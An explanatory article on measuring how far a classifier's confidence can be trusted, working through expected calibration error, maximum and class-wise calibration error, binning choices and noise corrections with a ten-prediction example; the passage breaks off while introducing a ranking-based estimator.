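# Expected calibration error, prediction rejection ratio and prediction stability: measuring how far a classifier's confidence can be trusted

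## What the three metrics measure and the data they need

Expected calibration error (ECE), the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) and prediction stability are three measures of how reliable a classifier's confidence is. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of animals into species or scans into "healthy" and "diseased". It usually outputs a probability for every class, and the probability of the class it picks serves as its confidence. People use this confidence to decide which answers to act on and which to hand to a human. Its reliability varies from one classifier to the next, so it has to be measured. All three metrics need only a list of predicted probabilities and the correct answers.

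### Class probabilities and confidence

A neural network for classification first computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is usually taken as the confidence, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

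Because softmax uses an exponential, small changes in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but raising the first logit to 3 raises its probability to 0.84. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute the high confidence of many wrong answers to this property. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. A softmax output has the form of a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it matches how often the answer is right.

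When it does match, the classifier is calibrated. In the standard illustration, given by Guo and colleagues, about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should be correct. They found that a small network from the 1990s was roughly calibrated on a set of images in 100 classes, while a much deeper and more accurate one had an average confidence well above its accuracy. This result probably doesn't hold for neural networks in general, though it is often repeated as if it did. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) describes a muddled literature in which work from 2005 found networks reasonably calibrated, Guo and colleagues found the opposite in 2017, and work from 2021 found that the networks of that year were calibrated.

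### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that a classifier gets right. A model with 95% accuracy is wrong on about one input in twenty, but a user can't tell from that figure which answers are wrong.

*Robuscope*, an article by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, points out that a highly accurate model may make all its errors in one class, possibly the one where mix-ups do most harm. A table of errors by class would show this, but making one requires the correct answers, which nobody has when the model is in use. Confidence is useful because it is available at that moment for each answer. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network is unsure, and a diagnosis system that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

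Withholding an answer in this way is called abstaining. Under the usual rule, described by Rabanser and Papernot (2025) in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the classifier answers only if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Abstaining can greatly lower the error rate. In an example from Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, an image classifier is right on about 95% of all inputs. When it answers only the 80% of inputs where it is most confident, it is right on 99.5% of them.

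That only works if the wrong answers tend to come with low confidence, and accuracy doesn't measure this either. Fraunhofer IKS's *Artificial intelligence in medicine* therefore advises that, when two models are equally accurate, the one that assigns high uncertainty to its wrong predictions is preferable.

### Ten predictions to work with

The table below lists ten predictions from an imaginary three-class classifier, sorted by confidence. Every formula in the later sections uses these rows.

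| No. | Highest probability (confidence) | Second-highest probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.04 | right |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.05 | right |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.07 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.10 | right |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.14 | right |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.23 | right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.40 | right |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.43 | wrong |

The third probability is 1 minus the other two (0.10 in row 10, for example). Seven of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.70. Mean confidence is higher, at 0.78, so the classifier is overconfident on average.

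The wrong answers have lower confidence on average than the right ones, 0.67 against 0.83. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw the same pattern in real networks, but they also found that the confidence number alone can be a weak guide. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean confidence of the wrong answers was still 80%. If the classifier here abstains below 0.70, it withholds rows 8, 9 and 10, which removes two errors and one right answer. Row 4 is also wrong, but it stays in because its confidence is 0.91. A threshold high enough to withhold it would also withhold rows 5, 6 and 7, which are all right.

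### The question behind each metric

ECE measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over all levels of confidence. The ideal is zero. For example, about 70% of the answers given at about 70% confidence should be right.

PRR measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It compares how much faster errors disappear when one discards the least confident answers first, rather than at random, with the improvement achieved by an oracle, an ideal ordering that discards every wrong answer before any right one. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines the scale so that the oracle scores 1, random order scores 0, and the score is negative when right answers are rated more uncertain than wrong ones. PRR is also used outside classification. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) applies it to programs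 that convert sentences into graphs of their meaning, with a quality score for each graph in place of right or wrong.

Prediction stability is the average difference between the highest and second-highest class probabilities, calculated separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The average should be high for correct predictions and low for incorrect ones.

A classifier can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and has a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction, right or wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

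Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Model B is badly calibrated. Its answers at 0.6 are always right and its answers at 0.4 are always wrong, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4 at both levels. But an investor who ignores every prediction at 0.4 will never act on a wrong one. The models also differ in the gap between their top two probabilities. Galil and colleagues don't specify the second probability, but with three classes it can't vary much. Model A's gap is at least 0.90 whether it is right or wrong, while Model B's is at least 0.2 when it is right and at most 0.1 when it is wrong.

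Model B is better for the investor, who can choose not to act, while model A is much better for a system that must answer every time. Galil and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric has to depend on the application, and they recommend looking at several metrics when no application is fixed.

### Robuscope and its input file

ECE and PRR come from different lines of research. Guo and colleagues credit ECE to work from 2015, and *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* credits PRR to work from 2017. Robuscope, an online tool from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (Fraunhofer IKS), reports both alongside prediction stability. The Bavarian economics ministry funded the work. According to the institute's *Robuscope* service page, the tool is meant for safety-critical uses such as medical technology and autonomous driving, and its first version concentrates on image recognition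 and general classification. The tool is based partly on the institute's own research, including *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020), whose premise is that accurate networks often estimate their own uncertainty poorly.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Upload and Evaluate your Model* takes a file of at most 4 GB in JSON, a common text format for data, and doesn't need the model or the images. Each entry holds a list with one probability per class and a label, which is the position of the correct class in that list, counting from zero. For example, the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 with the label 2 describe a correct prediction of the third class. The first field is called "predictions" in the instructions but "prediction" in the sample files. The institute sets no minimum number of entries but recommends at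 least 30 per class. That makes 90 for three classes, so the ten rows above are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a real classifier.

One upload can contain several datasets, each with a type. The default type, "in-distribution", is an ordinary test set. An "out-of-distribution" dataset contains inputs of a kind the model was never designed for, and a "corrupted" dataset contains distorted inputs.

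Each row of the ten-row table contains an entry's two highest probabilities and whether the highest belongs to the labelled class. ECE and PRR need only the highest probability (the confidence) and the outcome, while prediction stability also needs the second-highest probability. The full file also records which class the model confused with which, but the table omits this.

The file contains no inputs, so it can't be used to find out why row 4 was wrong or whether a slightly darker photograph would have changed the answer. Prediction stability doesn't measure the effect of such changes, though its name may suggest that it does. "Wrong" only means that the prediction differs from the label, and labels contain mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot also stress that some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would err on them. The file doesn't distinguish mislabelled or ambiguous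 images from those the classifier simply got wrong.

Henne and colleagues found that deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, can substantially reduce the errors that remain among confident predictions, with a moderate reduction in performance. A user can upload the ensemble's averaged probabilities but not the disagreement between its members, which might be a better sign that a prediction is wrong.

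### Why the data must be held out

The predictions in the file have to come from inputs that the classifier did not see in training. This matters at least as much for measuring confidence as for measuring accuracy. Training adjusts a network to lower a loss that depends on the probability it assigns to the correct class. Guo and colleagues explain that once the network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. This does no visible harm on the training data, because nearly all the predictions there are correct.

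Carrell and colleagues tracked ECE while training a network to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 training images and 100 passes over them. Early on, ECE was below 0.05 on both the training images and fresh ones, even though the network still got more than 20% of the fresh ones wrong. By the end, ECE was close to zero on the training images but had climbed nearly to the error rate on fresh ones. When a network is almost certain of everything, its confidence is near 1, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is about equal to its error rate. If such a network errs on 10% of new inputs, its ECE will be about 0.10 on those inputs but about zero on the training data.

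The other two metrics are no more useful on training data. If the classifier makes no errors there, PRR is undefined because there are none to sort, and there are no incorrect predictions over which to average the top-two gap.

The data must also be separate from any used to adjust the confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling, for example, softens or sharpens all the probabilities with a single parameter fitted on labelled examples. Guo and colleagues require a validation set for this step, separate from the training data, and test on a third set. Histogram binning, an older method, shows the danger of reusing data most clearly. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its group. In the table, rows 1 to 4 all have a confidence above 0.90 and three of them are right, so all four get a new confidence of 0.75. Doing the same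 for the remaining rows brings ECE on these ten predictions to exactly zero, whatever the classifier was like. That zero follows from the arithmetic and is no evidence about new predictions. Temperature scaling has much less room to fit the data because it has only one parameter, but its results on the examples used for tuning still tend to be optimistic.

Held-out data can also mislead if they differ from the data the classifier receives in use. Fraunhofer IKS's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, Robuscope's sample report on an image classifier, recommends relying on the confidences only if the data in the application resemble the test data. The institute also allows users to upload results for sample data instead of real data, which helps with confidentiality, but the metrics then describe the classifier's behaviour on the sample. Robuscope cannot check any of this. A file of training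 predictions has the same format as a file of test predictions and would very likely get a better report, so whoever compiles the file has to keep track of where its rows came from.

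## Computing expected calibration error from binned confidences

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every level of confidence. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the correct class and P̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where the upright bar stands for "given that". Real classifiers miss this target, and ECE is the average size of the miss:

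$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\big|\,\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over all the inputs the classifier could receive, so common levels of confidence count for more than rare ones. Suppose a classifier answers half its inputs with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and answers the other half with confidence 0.6 and gets 65% right. Its ECE is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.05, or 0.075. Because of the absolute value, confidence that is 0.05 too low counts as much as confidence that is 0.05 too high.

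Both definitions concern groups of predictions. As *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out, they don't show which individual predictions to trust.

### Why the confidences need bins

The second formula requires the accuracy at each exact confidence. Guo and colleagues explain that nobody can compute this from a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share a value. No two predictions in the ten-row table have the same confidence.

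Treating each row as its own group gives a poor measure of calibration, because a single prediction has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Row 1 would be off by 0.02 and row 4 by 0.91, and the average over all ten rows would be 0.32. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates the problem with two predictions at 0.7. The right one is off by 0.3 and the wrong one by 0.7, however well calibrated the classifier is. A perfectly calibrated classifier that always answered at 0.7 would be off by 0.42 on average, and only one that was always certain and always right would score zero.

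The usual solution is to pool predictions with similar confidence into bins. A bin with several predictions can have an accuracy between 0 and 1, which can be compared with the bin's mean confidence. Binning loses some detail. A bin from 0.8 to 1.0 groups confidences of 0.82 and 0.98 together, so the result depends on where the bins lie. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, also warn that errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin.

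### The formula and the procedure

With N predictions in B bins, of which bin b holds n_b, the binned version of ECE is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

acc(b) is the fraction of correct predictions in bin b, and conf(b) is the mean confidence in that bin. The following steps compute expected calibration error from a file of probabilities and labels.

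1. Find the highest probability in each entry and check whether its position matches the label.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. Compute the mean confidence and the accuracy of every bin that isn't empty.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two.
5. Multiply each difference by the bin's share of all predictions, and add up the results.

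Empty bins add nothing to the expected calibration error. Some bins are bound to be empty because the highest of K class probabilities can't be less than 1/K. A three-class classifier, for example, never puts anything into a bin that ends at 0.2. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that with two classes, every bin below 0.5 stays empty. The procedure also needs a rule for confidences that fall exactly on the edge between two bins, though none of the ten in the table do.

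Ten, 15 or 20 bins are typical according to Lane. Five are enough for ten predictions:

| Bin | Rows | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | none | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | none | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9, 10 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7, 8 | 0.665 | 0.500 | 0.165 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.833 | 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.045 |

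The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.080, which means confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. The top bin contributes most because it holds six of the ten predictions, even though its gap is less than half that of the bin below.

The top bin is overconfident by 0.075 because row 4, answered with confidence 0.91, is wrong. If the classifier had got row 4 right at the same confidence, accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, but ECE would worsen slightly, to 0.090. All six answers in the bin would be right, but their mean confidence would still be 0.908, so the bin would be underconfident by 0.092.

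### Why ECE can't be less than mean confidence minus accuracy

For the ten predictions, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.08, the same as ECE. The two are equal because no bin's accuracy is higher than its mean confidence. If some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, their gaps would partly cancel in the overall difference but not in ECE, so ECE would be larger.

Hanada and Futami write binned ECE in a second, equivalent form. A bin's gap multiplied by its share of the predictions equals the difference between the sum of its confidences and its number of right answers, divided by N. For the three occupied bins, the confidences add up to 1.02, 1.33 and 5.45, and the numbers of right answers are 1, 1 and 5, so the differences are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.45. These add up to 0.80, and dividing by N = 10 gives an ECE of 0.080.

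All three differences are positive, because the classifier is overconfident in every occupied bin. Taking absolute values changes nothing, and the sum is simply total confidence minus total right answers. If some bins were underconfident, their differences would be negative. They would partly cancel the others in the overall comparison of mean confidence with accuracy, but not in ECE, which drops the signs before adding. Hence

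$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \big|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\big|$$

The two sides are equal only if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident. The inequality holds for any choice of bins, so it can be used to check software. If a program returns an ECE clearly below this difference, it has a mistake or used different confidences.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example in which ECE is larger than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. It has nine predictions for pictures of cats, dogs and toads, again in five bins of equal width. Two bins are overconfident, while the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 is underconfident, with three of its four answers right at a mean confidence of 0.69. ECE is 0.104, but mean confidence exceeds accuracy by only 0.049. Similarly, if row 4 of the ten-row table counts as right, ECE is 0.090, but mean confidence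 is only 0.02 below accuracy.

Comparing only the two overall averages would miss most of the error in either case. Lane describes that comparison as ECE with a single bin and calls it crude for this reason. It does show the direction of the error, which ECE hides. Lane also lists a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute values. The usual formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a negative result indicates overconfidence. But the signed sum always equals accuracy minus mean confidence (here −0.08), so the bins don't affect it. Reporting ECE with mean confidence and accuracy gives the same information more plainly.

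### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The ten predictions give three points, (0.51, 0.50), (0.665, 0.50) and (0.908, 0.833), all below the diagonal. Each point's vertical distance from the diagonal is its bin's gap in the table above.

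Many authors draw bars instead of points. Lane prefers lines because they make the shape easier to see. He recommends placing each marker at the bin's mean confidence, since a marker at the bin's centre can mislead when the predictions aren't spread evenly across the bin. In the example, centring the markers would move the point (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.50), on the diagonal, and its small gap would disappear. The next point would move from 0.665 to 0.70, and its gap would grow from 0.165 to 0.20.

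The diagram's main weakness is that it doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues note. In the example, the middle point stands out most but is based on only two predictions. A bin of two can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1, so one different answer would have moved that point by half the height of the diagram. Printing the counts beside the points or drawing a histogram underneath shows the bin sizes, and error bars help show how uncertain each bin's accuracy is. The diagram is quite informative with more data. Lane generated 500 predictions from a known curve of accuracy against confidence, and a diagram with ten bins reproduced the curve's approximate shape.

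### Maximum calibration error

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{b}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

For the ten predictions, MCE is 0.165, from the bin between 0.6 and 0.8. It can't be smaller than ECE, since an average never exceeds its largest value. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, describe calibration as an inherently local property, so any single figure depends on how one combines the local errors. ECE weights them by how often each level of confidence occurs, and MCE uses only the largest. A third option is to square the gaps, average them with the same weights and take the square root. This root-mean-square calibration error gives large gaps more influence than ECE does, and is 0.094 here.

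Guo and colleagues recommend MCE for high-risk applications, where the worst case may matter more than the average. But the worst case often comes from a nearly empty bin. In their results, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 4.6% and an MCE of 33.8% on CIFAR-10. One method of adjusting its confidences after training cut ECE to 0.54% but raised MCE to 72.6%. Assuming that both figures use the same bins, the worst bin can have held at most about 75 of the 10,000 test images, because a larger one would by itself have pushed ECE above 0.54%. Whether those few images matter depends on the application, and a user needs to know the size of the worst bin as well as the MCE to decide.

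The abbreviation is a trap as well. Lane also records MCE as the name of a different measure, an average of errors over classes.

### Calibration of the predicted class, of each class and of the whole vector

Everything so far uses only the probability of the predicted class. This is the most common form of calibration, and often the only one that can be checked, because some classifiers output nothing else. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an image contains a person, an animal or no creature. Suppose it gives "no creature" a probability of 0.7 in two images, but puts most of the rest on "person" in one and on "animal" in the other. ECE treats the two predictions the same, although a self-driving car should probably respond to them differently.

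Per-class calibration, usually called class-wise calibration, checks the probability of every class separately. Among all inputs to which the classifier gives a 0.1 probability of "dog", a tenth should be dogs, even though the classifier rarely predicts "dog" at such a low probability. To measure it, one computes a separate ECE for each class, using that class's probability as the confidence and its frequency in each bin in place of the accuracy, and then averages the results.

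The ten-row table doesn't identify the classes, so it can't be used here, but Pavlovic's nine predictions include the probabilities for every class. With the same five bins, the error is 0.22 for cats, 0.26 for dogs and 0.24 for toads, an average of 0.24. That is more than twice the ECE of 0.104 for the predicted class. Much of the difference may be chance, since there are only nine pictures, but the two figures are not interchangeable.

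Errors in different classes can also cancel when we check only the confidence in the predicted class. A classifier might answer "cat" 50 times and "dog" 50 times, each with confidence 0.8. If 45 of the cat answers and 35 of the dog answers are right, 80 of the 100 are right and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated, yet it is underconfident about cats and overconfident about dogs. A separate reliability diagram for each class would show this.

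For this reason Lane calls per-class calibration the more restrictive of the two. However, *Classifier Calibration* (2021) constructs a classifier that is calibrated for each class but not for the predicted class. This is possible because the two checks group the inputs differently. The per-class check groups all inputs with a probability of 0.4 for class 1. The check on the predicted class uses only those where 0.4 is the highest probability, so it includes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) but leaves out (0.4, 0.6, 0.0). Class 1 can therefore occur 40% of the time in the whole group but at a different rate among the inputs where it is the predicted class.

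Full-vector calibration rules out both kinds of failure. It requires that, among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. Of ten inputs that receive (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), one should belong to the first class, two to the second and seven to the third. A decision that depends on an unlikely but dangerous class would ideally use a classifier that meets this condition. Such a classifier is therefore also calibrated in the other two ways.

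Full-vector calibration is very hard to measure. Dividing each class's probability into five intervals gives 25 combinations with three classes and about 1,000 with ten, so most bins would hold few predictions or none. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* offers diagrams for three and four classes. Estimating the error directly is much harder for an image classifier with 1,000 classes, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of classes (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *h-calibration*). Posocco and Bonnefoy report that full-vector calibration is almost never used in practice. For most users, the realistic choice is to report ECE for the predicted class and add the per-class errors when some classes matter more than others.

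### Where ECE comes from

Research on calibration is much older than machine learning and owes a good deal to weather forecasting, but ECE is more recent. In 2015, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht defined ECE and MCE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* to test a method for correcting a classifier's probabilities. They worked with two classes and ten bins, and compared the predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positive cases in each bin. In one of their simulations, a classifier was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.14. Its probabilities must have been far too cautious, because overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was 1%.

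Two years later, Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure and applied it to the predicted class in multiclass networks. Lane credits their paper with a surge of interest that has since produced about ten new calibration metrics a year. Some authors now prefer to call it "estimated" or "empirical" calibration error, because a sum over bins isn't a true expectation.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition of ECE doesn't specify how to form the bins or what to do with more than two classes, which leaves room for several versions. Published ECE values are therefore hard to compare unless each paper reports the number and type of bins and which probabilities it put into them.

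## Checking whether an expected calibration error can be trusted

With five bins of equal width, the ten-row table has an ECE of 0.080. Ten bins of equal width give a very different answer:

| Bin | Rows | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10 | 0.470 | 0 | +0.470 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 9 | 0.550 | 1 | −0.450 | 0.045 |
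| 0.6 to 0.7 | 8 | 0.620 | 0 | +0.620 | 0.062 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.710 | 1 | −0.290 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 5, 6 | 0.840 | 1 | −0.160 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1 to 4 | 0.943 | 0.750 | +0.193 | 0.077 |

The contributions add up to 0.292, more than three times the earlier value, although the classifier and its answers are the same. For example, the classifier is overconfident by 0.47 on row 10 and underconfident by 0.45 on row 9. These errors nearly cancelled in a shared bin, leaving a gap of 0.010, but in separate bins both count in full. Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, and with one row per bin ECE reaches the 0.32 of the previous section.

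### Wide bins and thin bins

Neither value is clearly right, because wide and thin bins fail in opposite ways. A wide bin can hide real errors. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes a constructed classifier whose accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below its stated probability, 25 times over the range. The average squared gap between accuracy and stated probability is 0.04, but ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of it. The example is contrived, since a trained classifier's accuracy usually changes more smoothly, but a milder version is plausible.

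Bins with few predictions add spurious error to the ECE, most of all when each bin holds a single prediction. More data doesn't help if the number of bins grows at the same rate. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a perfectly calibrated classifier's ECE then stays above a fixed positive value, which the paper calls a noise floor.

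They also show that the number of bins matters less when the test set is very large. They ran an image classifier on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and varied the number of bins from 8 to 1,024. Their version of ECE, which weights each bin by its width, stayed relatively stable on the full set. On single classes of about 1,300 images each, it varied enormously even with modest changes in the number of bins.

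No method can avoid both problems without assuming something about the classifier. Chatterjee and Barber restate a known result for the squared version of ECE. If a classifier's probabilities cover a range around 0.5, then for any estimator there is some pattern of outcomes on which its average estimate is off by at least 0.125, however large the test set. This is because accuracy could in principle jump up and down between confidences too close together for any test set to reveal it. Every remedy below therefore either assumes something, usually that accuracy changes smoothly or in one direction, or gives only a partial answer.

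### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier

One can calculate the size of the noise. Suppose a bin holds n predictions, all with confidence p, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, so each prediction is right with probability p. The accuracy in the bin then varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). ECE uses the absolute gap. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. So

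$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - p\big| \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If N predictions fill B bins equally, each bin holds N/B of them. When p is similar in all bins, the ECE of the perfect classifier is about

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{N}}$$

The noise grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions, so halving it takes four times as much data. With p = 0.8, the formula gives these values:

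| Predictions | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

An ECE of 0.04 from 1,000 predictions in 15 bins is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, but the same value from 10,000 predictions is strong evidence. The noise is lower at high confidence, about 0.007 for 10,000 predictions in 15 bins at p = 0.95. The 110-layer network in the previous section had an ECE of 4.6% on 10,000 images before adjustment and 0.54% after. The first value is far above the noise, but a perfectly calibrated network could easily have the second.

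The formula is only rough when bins hold a handful of predictions. A simulation is more accurate and works with any bins. It keeps the confidences, randomly marks each prediction right with probability equal to its confidence, computes ECE, and repeats this many times. For the ten confidences in the table, we can calculate without simulation that a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of 0.17 with five bins and 0.27 with ten. The observed ECE is 0.080 with five bins, which is below the corresponding average, and 0.292 with ten, which is only slightly above it, so these ten predictions provide no evidence that the classifier is miscalibrated.

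Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation of this kind a million times in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, each time with 200 predictions and confidences modelled on a real image network. With 15 equal-width bins, the perfectly calibrated model systematically appeared to have a large calibration error.

Subtracting the perfect classifier's average ECE from the observed ECE would overcorrect, because noise inflates ECE only where a bin's true gap is small enough for the noise to flip its sign. If the true gap is 0.10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.015, the noise raises the observed gap about as often as it lowers it, so its effect averages out. This is why Roelofs and colleagues find that the upward bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. With few bins and plenty of data, the bias can even be negative, because cancellation within bins then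 lowers ECE more than noise raises it.

### Changing the bins or correcting for noise

Many authors replace bins of equal width with equally filled bins, also called equal-mass or adaptive bins. They sort the predictions by confidence and cut the list into groups of the same size. For the ten-row table, five such bins hold two rows each and give an ECE of 0.158, about twice the value for five bins of equal width. The bin with rows 3 and 4 contributes most to this error, with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.5.

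Equally filled bins can still reduce the bias for typical networks. In the squared version of ECE, which Roelofs and colleagues used, sampling noise adds about p(1−p)/N per occupied bin, where p is the bin's expected accuracy and N is the total number of predictions. A bin around 0.5 adds 0.25/N even if it is nearly empty, while a bin around 0.99 adds only 0.01/N. Image networks tend to give most answers at high confidence, so bins of equal width include several sparse ones at middling confidence that each add a lot of noise, whereas most equally filled bins lie near 1. The drawback is that a few equally filled bins may cover all the unsure predictions, so the method assumes that accuracy follows confidence fairly closely across that wide range.

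A debiased estimate leaves the bins alone and subtracts the noise. This works neatly for squared gaps, because the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the bin's accuracy. One therefore computes

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\big(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(b)\,\big(1-\mathrm{acc}(b)\big)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

For the ten rows in five bins of equal width, the squared gaps average 0.009 and the correction is 0.117. The result is negative, and the usual practice is to report zero. Debiasing doesn't correct errors that cancel inside a bin, so it assumes the bins are narrow enough. It also can't handle a bin with a single prediction, because the correction would divide by zero.

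Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to choose the number of bins. Their method increases the number of equally filled bins from one until accuracy is no longer monotone, meaning that some bin has a lower accuracy than the one below it in confidence. It then uses the last number of bins for which accuracy was still monotone. The method can't choose five bins for the ten rows, because accuracy would fall from 1 for rows 5 and 6 to 0.5 for rows 3 and 4, which have higher confidence.

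The method assumes that a classifier's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, so it treats any observed fall as noise. Roelofs and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this of models trained in the usual way, but the reasoning holds exactly only with unlimited data and no distribution shift. If a classifier has a real cluster of confident mistakes, the resulting dip in accuracy will make the method stop at a few wide bins, which may hide the cluster.

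### Estimates without bins

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, replace the bins with a recalibration function, a small second model that predicts accuracy from the classifier's probabilities. They divide the test set into five parts, fit the function on four of them and apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every part has had its turn. For the ordinary absolute gap, the function only needs to show whether a confidence is too low or too high. Write pᵢ for the confidence, yᵢ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and sᵢ for the direction, which is +1 if the function puts the accuracy above pᵢ and −1 if it puts it below. The estimate is

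$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(y_i - p_i)$$

The terms average to the true gap where the direction is correct and to minus the gap where it is wrong, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true calibration error, whatever function one fits. Binned ECE has the same form, but it takes each bin's direction from the same outcomes it then averages, so noise always counts as a gap. V-ECE gives too low an estimate when the recalibration function is poor. It also takes longer to compute, about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop for two-class problems.

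Chatterjee and Barber's ranking-based estimate, rankECE, is much simpler. One sorts the predictions by confidence, takes each outcome minus its confidence, multiplies the differences of neighbouring predictions, adds up the products and divides by N:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} (y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1})$$

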